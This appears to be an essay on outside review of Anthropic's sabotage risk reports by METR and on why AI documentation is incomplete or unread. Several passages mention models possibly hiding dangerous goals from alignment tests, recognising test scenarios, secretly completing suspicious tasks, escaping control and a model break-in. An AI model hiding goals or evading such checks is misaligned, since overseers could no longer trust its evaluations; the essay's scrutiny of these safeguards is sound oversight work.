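The first review covered Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared a draft with a small METR team on August 20, and the two organisations discussed it in a shared Slack channel. The final review is dated October 28, about ten weeks later. Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team reviewed the report in parallel, and METR read a draft of that review. This let METR see what insiders doubted, but it probably also made METR more likely to look for the same problems.

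METR had to take a lot of what Anthropic told it on trust, so it sent the company an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain why. One assumption was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a relevant capability. Another was that Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities. It is easier to hold a company to account for a wrong answer to a direct question than for a gap in a report, which may be an oversight.

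METR took two steps to make false answers riskier for Anthropic. It asked Anthropic to let employees read the company's answers, and it got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen them. By the time METR finished, it had interviewed only one. That person's beliefs were broadly consistent with the checklist, but one volunteer's account is weak evidence that the answers were accurate. METR also couldn't publish the answers.

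The most useful result came from a follow-up question. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can make the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nobody could have found this error by reading the draft more carefully.

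An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, and the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones. Some of the issues in the final version were new, so Anthropic must have dealt with more than 11 of the original 23.

### Three weeks with the Opus 4.6 report

METR's next review of this kind, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, has a fuller record. It covers a report on Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic shared with METR on February 11, 2026, including the passages Anthropic planned to redact. METR's team could comment in the document and talk to Anthropic's staff in a joint Slack channel. The team asked for clarification or more information on more than two dozen points, some of which took several messages to settle. Anthropic also shared a draft of its internal team's review.

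On February 25, METR sent Anthropic a draft of its review. Anthropic revised the report in response and sent the new version on March 3. The next day, METR sent Anthropic two reviews to check before publication, one of the original report and one of the revision. The whole exchange took three weeks, down from ten for the pilot, probably in part because both sides had done it before.

Three weeks was still too long for the review to affect the model's release, since the model had been public for weeks when METR finished. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use without major incidents. That record is reasonable evidence about the model, but it didn't exist when Anthropic decided to release the model.

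### How METR rated the claims

METR rated the report's major claims in three ways. Adequacy of information covers whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly or left ambiguities it could easily have cleared up. Analytical rigor covers whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether Anthropic was realistic about the strength of its evidence. Agreement is METR's own view of the claim, which can draw on evidence from other sources.

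Each objection also got a severity label:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Minor issue | Very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion |
| Significant issue | Creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim, but METR doesn't think it affects the key conclusion |
| Critical issue | Likely to affect the key conclusion |

METR found no critical issues. Of the 15 claims it rated in the original report, eight had significant issues with analytical rigor. METR found the information adequate for every claim where it rated information. So Anthropic had mostly explained its evidence well, and more explanation alone wouldn't have fixed the main problems. Anthropic couldn't have told from a single overall grade that these problems were in the analysis rather than the information.

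The separate rating for agreement is useful too. Here is how METR rated the report's four central claims (shortened here) before and after the revision.

| Claim | Rigor, original | Rigor, revised | Agreement, original | Agreement, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce dangerous goals | Significant issues | Sufficient | Mostly agree | Agree |
| 2. The alignment tests found no evidence of such goals | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree | Agree |
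| 3. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Significant issues | Significant issues | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| 4. The model's limits make ambitious harm very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards | Significant issues | Significant issues | Agree | Agree |

METR agreed with Claim 4 but found significant issues with the argument for it. A reviewer who could only approve or object would have had to leave out one of these opinions. If the reviewer had approved, Anthropic might have reused the same argument for a later model, when the conclusion might no longer be true.

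A weakness of the labels is that each one reflects only a single issue's effect on the key conclusion, so several significant issues could together undermine the conclusion without any of them counting as critical. METR partly made up for this in its prose by marking as a significant issue that the evidence for Claim 3, taken together, didn't strongly support the claim, and by warning in its summary that several subclaims were weak. But someone who looked only for the word "critical" would miss these warnings.

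### What the revision removed

METR's second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* lists the issues that the revision removed: two significant issues, six minor ones, and one that the two organisations had already resolved by correspondence. The original review had eight significant and 15 minor issues, so six significant and nine minor ones remained.

Anthropic could fix many of the removed issues by improving the text. One significant issue was that Anthropic's argument for Claim 1 focused on reinforcement learning, although dangerous goals might also come from other stages of training. The other was that Anthropic hadn't stated clearly enough which capabilities a model would need to commit sabotage, ideally in a testable form. Two of the minor issues concerned single sentences whose reasoning Anthropic hadn't explained.

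Most of the significant issues that remained required new evidence, not just edits to the text. For example, METR thought models could probably recognise many of Anthropic's test scenarios as artificial, and wanted the company to investigate how often this happened and how it changed the models' behaviour. A drop in the number of open issues is therefore a poor measure of how much safer the decision has become, since the easiest issues to close are usually about wording.

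One exception would have been easy to fix. Anthropic had listed the load-bearing claims that had to remain true for its assessment to apply to later models. METR wanted the list to include the claim that no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale in a way that gave the model more opportunity for sabotage than it had at Anthropic. The 2025 report had included this claim, but readers who hadn't seen that report could easily miss its absence from the new one. The revision still omitted it.

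METR and Anthropic settled some issues in private. Anthropic had used an automated scan to check whether its training tasks rewarded the model for seeking power, and METR originally saw a significant gap in the information about this scan. Anthropic then told METR more about the results and about further scans. It also disclosed that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, and that staff had done a basic manual check of those tasks. METR then downgraded the issue to minor.

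In another exchange, Anthropic told METR that one of its experiments had methodological problems, and that the model was probably less capable of secretly completing suspicious tasks than the report indicated. METR became slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. Reviewers will lose much more trust if they learn about an error from someone else, so authors have reason to disclose corrections even though they may be tempted to withhold them when they expect this response.

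METR marked three of the original issues as "resolved by private correspondence". Public readers can see from this label that a question came up, but they have to trust METR that the answer was good. In one of these cases, METR had asked for the model's score on a test that Anthropic considered too unreliable to use. Anthropic first told METR privately that performance was low. It then added information to the revised report, and METR removed the issue from its second review. Adding the information to the report is better if it isn't sensitive, because later readers can see the answer.

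METR recommends reading the first review, even though the second covers the newer text, because the first assesses the report as METR originally received it. Someone who read only the second would see fewer issues and might think Anthropic's first draft was better than it was.

### "0 of 16"

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff to show that Opus 4.6 couldn't yet do the work of a junior researcher. It reported that "0 of 16 participants" believed better tools and software could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

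METR compared this sentence with the system card for the same model. According to the system card, three of the 16 had first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. The risk report gave only the final result and left out the original five of 16, or 31%.

The five might have misunderstood the question, in which case the follow-up would have made the result more accurate. But METR pointed out that the follow-up might also have pressured them to change their answers, and that it couldn't tell how much this mattered without a more detailed description of the follow-up. If Anthropic questioned only the people who had answered yes, the number of yes answers could go down but not up. A fairer follow-up would have included some of the 11 who answered no.

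A reader doesn't need experience with AI to notice this. A social scientist would probably have asked how Anthropic did the survey, and a lawyer comparing two documents about the same product might have found the discrepancy even faster. Anthropic hadn't concealed the original answers, but it had published them in a separate document from the argument, and most readers of the argument wouldn't look up the survey.

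METR called the wording a minor issue, and the issue remained in the review of the revised report. METR was more concerned about the reliance on the survey. One of its two major objections to the report was that Anthropic provided very limited evidence about the upper limit of the model's ability to work on its own. METR didn't think a small staff survey would reliably catch worrying new capabilities, and recommended more rigorous tests.

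### From reading the report to working inside the company

In May 2026, METR published two versions of a review of a different argument, from Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research and development was very low. Even the updated version of *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. METR used some non-public information from an earlier review, which is one advantage of returning to the same reviewers, since new ones would have had to know the information existed and ask for it.

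METR then published two reviews of the August 2026 report. For the October 20 review, on misalignment, Jurkovic and colleagues had only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their work as relatively lightweight. For the November 5 review, on automated research, METR had extensive internal data. The two reviews covered different sections, so differences in their findings can't be attributed to access alone, but their methods show what each kind of access allows.

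A reviewer who has only the report can check whether its argument is clear and consistent and whether its conclusion follows from the evidence given, but has to trust that the evidence is accurate and that Anthropic hasn't left out anything important. The team behind the November review could examine some of the evidence itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, ending on October 29, and did the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees' work. They interviewed Anthropic employees about 15 times and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

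Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR still couldn't use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models without restriction.

The data let METR make its own estimate as well as judge Anthropic's. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny reports a main measurement of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR described its conclusion as highly uncertain. Its best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up.

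The range is still wide after eleven weeks, but it is more useful to a reviewer than a confident phrase. A reader who expects only a small speed-up can see which choices of method would support that view.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But unlike Anthropic, METR thought these models had plausibly already crossed the "early warning threshold" for this danger. Executives deciding how soon to strengthen safeguards would need to know about that possibility, even if they accepted that the current risk was low.

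### What the public version left out

METR could also compare the public and private versions of the August report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes both. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

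Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. That is about 1.5% below 2, a tiny difference compared with the uncertainty in any such estimate. METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing the speed-up as about two rather than below two.

The public sentence accurately stated Anthropic's best guess, but a reader would reasonably take "not yet" to mean that the company was fairly sure. METR's published finding that the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold is much closer to the private wording. Anyone shortening a document for a wider audience could make the same mistake, because phrases such as "it seems plausible" look easy to cut. The writer should ask somebody who knows the long version whether the short one sounds more certain.

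Giving reviewers access to evidence can also expose errors before the reviewers read anything, because the company has to check that the evidence is complete. Anthropic's July search of about 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth break-in by a Claude model. Anthropic found the case in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, in a set that the July search had left out.

### Redactions and the right to veto

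METR's reviews contain confidential information, so Anthropic checks them before publication. Its powers, and how far it has used them, have varied.

| Review | What METR could use | What Anthropic could do | What changed in METR's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Unredacted drafts, internal material, written answers, calls with staff | Check the review before publication | Nothing |
| Opus 4.6, 2026 | The unredacted report, the internal review, answers to questions | Redact text or veto publication | METR reworded one minor issue |
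| October 2026 | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Redact text or veto publication | Minor wording and clarifications, with no change to the conclusions |
| November 2026 | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

A veto can weaken a review even if the company never uses it. Reviewers who know that Anthropic could block the whole document may soften a criticism without being asked. Readers also can't tell how many reviews a company has vetoed, so the published ones might be unusually favourable. For the Opus 4.6 report, METR had permission throughout to say publicly that it was doing a review, which was a good safeguard because people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR also wrote that it wanted to limit Anthropic's control to redactions in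 future.

In the pilot and the Opus 4.6 review, METR also checked the redactions Anthropic had made to its own report. It looked at what kind of text Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether Anthropic had balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether any of the missing text mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. METR thought all five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report were justified, although it thought Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. It also corrected some of the reasons Anthropic had given. Anthropic had attributed four redactions to "intellectual property protection", but one of those passages was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property.

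The pilot included another way to make a redaction less harmful. Anthropic had removed details of how much more computing power it had used to train Opus 4 than an earlier model. At METR's suggestion, it stated in the public report that it had given METR an estimate. Readers still couldn't see the number, but they knew an outsider had considered it. METR disclosed that it hadn't been able to verify the estimate directly.

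METR relied partly on redacted information when it agreed that the pilot's conclusion also applied to Opus 4.1, whereas the redacted parts of the Opus 4.6 report had little influence on its conclusions. The November redactions, which Anthropic made to METR's own text, were more serious. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this, and published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

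Broader access doesn't always lead to redactions on this scale. Earlier in 2026, METR studied the risk of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But the most informative evidence about how fast a company is improving its models may also be what its competitors most want, so the company may let METR publish less of it than of weaker evidence.

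### Whether to trust a judgement nobody can check

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra has argued against relying on opaque judgement, where readers get an expert's verdict but can't examine the basis for it.

In the November assessment, METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure about it. Redaction matters more when the evidence is ambiguous, because the verdict then depends partly on which experts the company gives access to. According to Brinsa, the estimate of a doubling was the judgement of most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment. This suggests that some of them may have disagreed, and outsiders can't weigh any dissenting views without seeing the evidence.

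Anthropic also has serious reasons for keeping the evidence confidential. It described the November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." If AI is already speeding up AI research dangerously, publishing the methods could make the problem worse. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says more generally that some of the company's information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of its computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

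That solution is much better than asking the public to trust the company alone. METR contradicted Anthropic on an important point and published the disagreement, which an evaluator under the company's control would have been unlikely to do. But Anthropic has both a safety reason and a commercial interest in making the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell which decided a particular case. And if Anthropic redacts most of the best evidence, METR can publish its conclusions but only part of its reasoning.

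A second evaluator could help. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and announced in October that it was in early discussions with other organisations, including Hugging Face. If one of them reviewed the same confidential evidence as METR and recorded its conclusions before seeing METR's, agreement between the two would be stronger evidence than either verdict alone. Disagreement would show the public how much the answer depends on who reviews the evidence. The drawback is that more people would have access to the confidential evidence.

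Confidentiality also makes it harder to bring in experts from other disciplines. METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six levels. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. During the pilot, METR could not share the report with the rest of its core staff until later in the process. A reviewer who notices that a question is about law or medicine can't forward the passage to a lawyer or a clinician. If a company wants those experts to check confidential evidence, it has to include them in the agreement from the start, before anyone knows exactly what it will need to ask them.

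## Why records are incomplete, outdated or unread

METR could ask Anthropic for information that a report left out. Most readers have only the document, and the sections that matter most to a safety review are often blank.

### The sections people leave empty

The best large counts of model documentation come from Hugging Face, where anyone can publish a model and its model card. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Fewer than half (32,111) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The paper then used keywords to check which standard sections each card included.

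| Section | All cards | Top 100 cards by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers usually describe a model's training, which they have just finished and whose settings are already saved in a file. They usually leave out the test results and limitations, which a clinician or lawyer would probably want to see first.

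The top cards are better, but a section can be present and still contain little information. About 89% of the limitations sections in the top 100 include a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model is "not intended for production". Across all the cards, only 8.1% of the sections on uses discuss improper uses. A keyword search can miss warnings that use unusual wording, so the real gaps may be somewhat smaller.

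Newer counts show little sign of improvement. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, July 2026) covers 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The study used a free tool that gathers what it can find about a model into a standard inventory. The tool found training or reference datasets for about 39% of the models, limitations for 17% and a safety-risk assessment for 10%. Nearly every model had text in the description field, but only 211 descriptions were more than placeholders. Some of the gaps come from the tool itself, since a few fields were empty for every model. The two studies also used different samples and methods, so their figures can't be used to calculate a trend.

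*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that the 100 Hugging Face model cards in its sample often mentioned safety, bias and limitations without describing them in any depth. Over 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, performance measures and computing needs, and about 60% covered uses the developer advised against. A reviewer who only checks that the headings are there would pass many of these cards.

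Some of the text comes from another system's documentation. Liang and colleagues found that 542 of the 639 environmental sections matched text that two automatic model-building tools insert. This is fairly harmless because the tools track the emissions themselves, but copied safety information is more dangerous. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer note in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) that the card for a modified model often extends the card for the original. Suppose a developer takes a chatbot that refuses most requests about poisons, trains it further on crime novels, and keeps the old card's test results. The further training may have weakened the refusals, but a security engineer reading the new card can't tell that nobody repeated the tests.

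### No reward and no time

In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) asked people who write documentation why they leave gaps. They interviewed 14 people on four teams at one large technology company in the summer of 2020, and asked each to answer the 51 questions in the datasheet template about a dataset they had used recently.

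Heger and colleagues analysed 11 of the resulting datasheets, and only one gave detailed answers throughout. Most participants answered the first part of a question and ignored the request to explain. When asked which tasks nobody should use the dataset for, five answered with some version of "no". People who didn't know an answer often left it blank, and only one checked an answer with a colleague. One participant explained, "My job is to ship stuff. Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork."

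This was extra work for a research project, and the researchers deliberately used the full list of questions without adapting it to each dataset. People would probably take more care if a launch depended on their answers. But lack of time wasn't the only problem, and an extra hour wouldn't help much if the writer doesn't understand why the questions are being asked. Participants mostly wanted to record whether they had permission to use a dataset, and had to be prompted before they connected the questions with possible harm.

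Chang and Custis (2022), in *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, found the same lack of reward more widely. They interviewed 24 practitioners in 11 countries, at large technology companies, consulting firms and smaller AI companies. Some engineers said documentation didn't count towards their performance evaluations or promotions, and managers and clients often set aside no time for it. One startup founder called it a "luxury". Another startup's chief technology officer couldn't justify hiring a risk manager because the board preferred to hire another data scientist. Everyone in the sample already worked on documentation, so the average company may well do worse.

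Some of the interviewees' companies made documentation hard to avoid by requiring it before a launch review, listing it among a project's deliverables, or holding meetings about the document itself. One participant prepared more carefully because colleagues from other departments would ask follow-up questions. Expecting such questions is a better incentive than a mandatory form, which a busy engineer can complete with one-line answers.

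### What people forget and what readers skip

The longer a team waits to write something down, the more its members forget and the more of them leave. One of Chang and Custis's interviewees described a model that had changed many times within a few months before its owner left the company. Large companies had particular trouble documenting older models for this reason.

Even on the day of a decision, the record may be incomplete because no one person knows enough to complete it. Heger and colleagues found that people who trained models often didn't know how someone else had collected the data, and trusted that person to have done it properly. The people who collected the data had trouble answering questions about labelling and preparation. Someone who writes a safety record alone will leave gaps like these blank or fill them with guesses.

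Keeping rough notes is an easy remedy. A consultant told Chang and Custis about saving important settings and measurements in a file throughout a project, then writing the documentation from it at the end. Other teams copied information from their task-tracking tickets. Such notes are unpolished, but they are dated and show what someone thought before knowing the outcome.

Records also go out of date after a team finishes them. Heger and colleagues asked participants for datasets that rarely change, but 10 of the 14 chose ones that grow continuously. Any answer about the size of these datasets is soon wrong. One participant said they wouldn't have much confidence in a two-year-old datasheet. The poison filter has the same problem, because the estimate of 500 harmful requests a day depends on who uses the assistant. Dating each figure, as well as the document, would show a reviewer which figures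 to question.

Records also go unread because people ask someone instead. One of Heger and colleagues' participants complained that "most people glance at the wiki page" and then arrange a meeting. Another admitted to getting as much information as possible from a colleague who was about to retire. A participant in Chang and Custis's study thought most people would call technical support before reading the instructions. Asking is often sensible when the document is poor. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) cites a study of 45 practitioners at 28 organisations, which found that documentation for public datasets was "never sufficient for model teams to understand the data".

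Unread records create a cycle, because writers put in less effort when nobody reads their work, and readers then have more reason to ask for a meeting instead. Reviewers who can't attend the meeting suffer most. Authors can help break the cycle by answering each question in the document and sending the person who asked a link. This may appeal to authors too, since one participant told Heger and colleagues that documentation should "Keep me out of trouble and keep me from being interrupted".

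### What has become routine since 2022

Those interviews are several years old, and practice has changed. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026) reviews 161 studies from 2019 to August 2025. "Responsible AI" here covers fairness, safety, privacy, transparency and similar concerns.

Studies up to 2022 often found no documentation of this work. More recent studies describe documentation as a standard activity with designated staff. Practitioners use model cards, datasheets and system cards, and some keep internal databases of failures that users report. Some people's performance targets now include good documentation for ongoing model tests, which is close to the reward that Heger's participants said they lacked.

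Teams in the same company still follow different standards, and it is still often unclear who owns a document. Documents don't connect well with companies' other governance tools, and staff struggle to keep them up to date when models change quickly. Many studies recommend that documentation cover early choices, such as how a team defined the problem, as well as the model's outputs. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Some practitioners worry that lack of time is reducing documentation to box-ticking, and startups find it hardest to get support.

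The progress that Deng and colleagues describe is compatible with the empty sections on Hugging Face, because their review covers companies, while many people who upload models are hobbyists or students. But most of the evidence of progress comes from what people told researchers. The review includes 106 studies that used interviews and only three that observed people at work. Employees can truthfully report that their company has a documentation process even if the documents are thin. To find out how much has changed, researchers would need to read companies' internal records, which few outsiders can do.

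### Whether AI can write the records

Software can already copy version numbers, training settings, licences and test scores from code and logs more reliably than a tired engineer can. In Erfan and colleagues' inventories, the fields that identify a model were complete for all 97,940 models, but the fields that need a person's explanation or judgement were mostly empty.

Toma and colleagues built MCGenie, a system that uses a language model to draft model cards from a model's files and any associated research paper. They compared its drafts with human-written cards for 48 popular models. 54% of the drafts were entirely correct. The rest typically had one inaccurate section, usually because the text was speculative or its citation didn't support it. The drafts resembled the human-written cards least in sections that need interpretation, such as caveats and recommendations.

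These results are good, but the 48 models all had long, detailed cards, which made the test easier. The quality of the drafts depended heavily on whether there was a paper, while settings files made hardly any difference. A model without a card is less likely to have a paper, so MCGenie may work worst for the models that most need it. Newer AI models would probably make fewer mistakes, but they still couldn't supply results for a test that nobody ran. Comparing a draft with the original card also can't reveal a limitation that both leave out.

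Reasons are harder for an AI model to generate than facts because many of them are never written down. The attempts to recover decisions from code showed that a model can produce a sensible reason that isn't the team's. The danger is greater if the model has been trained on thousands of good decision records and can imitate them.

MCTidy, a related tool by Toma and colleagues, only moves the text of an existing card under standard headings. The typical reorganised card lost 4.5% of the separate pieces of information in the original, or about three of the 69 in a typical card, so someone should check that no warnings were lost.

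Developers want AI to help with this kind of work, within limits. For *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues surveyed 860 Microsoft developers in July 2025 about where they did and didn't want AI. Of these, 532 answered questions about a group of tasks that included documentation, mentoring and communication. Across the whole survey, developers wanted AI to assemble material but not to take over what they saw as their craft, even when they thought AI could plausibly do it, because they cared about ownership and accountability. In the group that included documentation, one developer wanted help with "Everything" except "Communicating with coworkers".

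That exception matters for decision records, because explaining a decision to a lawyer or a clinician means communicating with coworkers. Developers wanted to know where an AI tool's information came from and how uncertain the tool was, to decide what it had authority to do, and to give it no more access than it needed. These conditions would suit decision records too. A sentence in a safety record could link to its source and carry a label if an AI model wrote it.

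Supporters of automation are mostly right that it solves the most common complaint, lack of time, for Hugging Face as a whole. Liang and colleagues had a Hugging Face staff member write cards for 42 popular models, which took an average of 40 minutes each. At that rate, writing cards by hand for all of the roughly 2.9 million public models that Erfan and colleagues counted would take almost two million hours.

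Lack of time is a much weaker reason for not documenting a single safety decision. Most of Heger's participants finished their datasheets in half an hour to three hours. A company that has spent months training a model can spare a few days to explain why it is releasing the model. If it doesn't, it has chosen to use staff time for other work. Automated drafts also still need people to check them. Almost half of MCGenie's drafts contained an error, and finding those errors meant checking every draft. AI also makes long documents easier to produce, which won't help readers who already skim.

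Writing documentation also helps the writer. Several of Heger's participants said the questions had made them think, including about other datasets. Heger and colleagues therefore recommend automating simple tasks but not responsibility. For the poison filter, software could fill in the catch rates and sample sizes, and an AI model could list the questions the draft doesn't answer. The owner should still write the reasons for choosing threshold B, even if the result is four clumsy sentences.

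### Records in court and in leaks

Teams sometimes leave information out of a record deliberately because it could be used against them in a lawsuit. According to the poison-filter record, 75 harmful requests a day will get past the filter, and the team rejected a setting that would have stopped 50 of them. Reviewers need this information, but if a poisoner uses the assistant, the victim's lawyer will want it too.

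In a study published in 2000, the economist Kip Viscusi asked almost 500 people eligible for jury service to judge companies in imaginary accident cases. They tended to punish a company more if it had weighed the cost of a safety improvement against the lives it would save. A company that fears such a jury might still do the analysis but avoid writing it down.

Companies try to control what their staff write. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had an illegal monopoly in search and criticised how far it had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail. Google had trained staff to add lawyers to sensitive emails, and many of its chat messages disappeared after 24 hours. Leaks can also lead companies to restrict what gets recorded. In September 2025 The Washington Post reported claims by current and former employees that Meta's lawyers had restricted research on children's safety in virtual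 reality after a leak of internal studies. Meta disputed the claims. AI companies employ the same kinds of lawyers and face the same courts, though neither case was about a decision to release an AI model.

A record can also protect people. One of Heger's participants hoped that datasheets would make engineers less afraid of a disciplinary committee, because engineers could use them to show that they had been careful. A company might also use a dated record to show a court that it took reasonable precautions given the evidence it had at the time. This works best if the precautions were reasonable, so careless companies have the least reason to keep records.

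Other industries have found partial solutions. A 2005 US law lets hospitals keep certain analyses of their mistakes confidential, while patients' ordinary medical records stay available to courts. In aviation, accident reports by the US National Transportation Safety Board can't be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages. A similar rule for AI could protect reviewers' comments and dissent but not the test results or the decision itself. But a victim might then never learn that an engineer had warned the company. Limiting the protection to companies that give the full record to a regulator would reduce this problem, though not remove it.

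Even without a new law, companies can keep legal advice in a separate document, so that their lawyers have less reason to restrict access to the safety reasoning. They can also protect people who report a missing or altered record. Deng and colleagues cite two studies that recommend a way for staff to raise concerns outside the company when internal channels fail. Such a system would at least make it riskier to delete an objection than to answer it, but how to support one remains an open question.

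### Whether better records reduce risk

A company whose records are complete, up to date and widely read might be more transparent without being any safer. It can describe a danger accurately, publish the description and release the model anyway.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives some grounds for this objection. It uses "risk mitigation" to mean measures that make harm less likely or less severe. By that definition, a document mitigates nothing until somebody acts on it. Even a well-written card can't warn readers about a misuse that nobody looked for, and the paper points out that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

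Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 models, and weekly downloads rose moderately compared with similar models that got no new card. This suggests that people notice documentation, but downloads don't measure safety. A card that persuaded people not to use an unsuitable model would have counted as a failure by this measure.

Defenders of documentation usually argue that it works indirectly, by giving someone the information and the chance to stop a bad decision. Researchers could test this with decisions that companies make often, such as changes to filters. They could randomly assign half of these decisions to get a full record, which reviewers from several disciplines would read before the change took effect. Teams would handle the other half as usual but spend the same number of extra hours on testing, because otherwise any benefit might come from the extra attention rather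 than the record.

The main outcome should be harm to people, such as the number of serious incidents within six months. If 10% of decisions normally led to a serious incident and good records halved that rate, the researchers would need about 435 decisions in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so several companies would probably have to take part. The researchers would also have to search equally hard for incidents in both groups. Good records make problems easier to find, which could make the group with good records look more dangerous even if it were safer.

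This design wouldn't work for major releases, which are too few, or for catastrophes, which the test is supposed to help prevent. In those cases, researchers could plant serious flaws in realistic release proposals, give executives either a full record with reviewers' comments or the company's usual summary, and count how often the executives delay or change the release. They could then compare this with how often the executives delay or change sound proposals. If executives with the full record notice more flaws but approve the same releases, the objection is right about that company.
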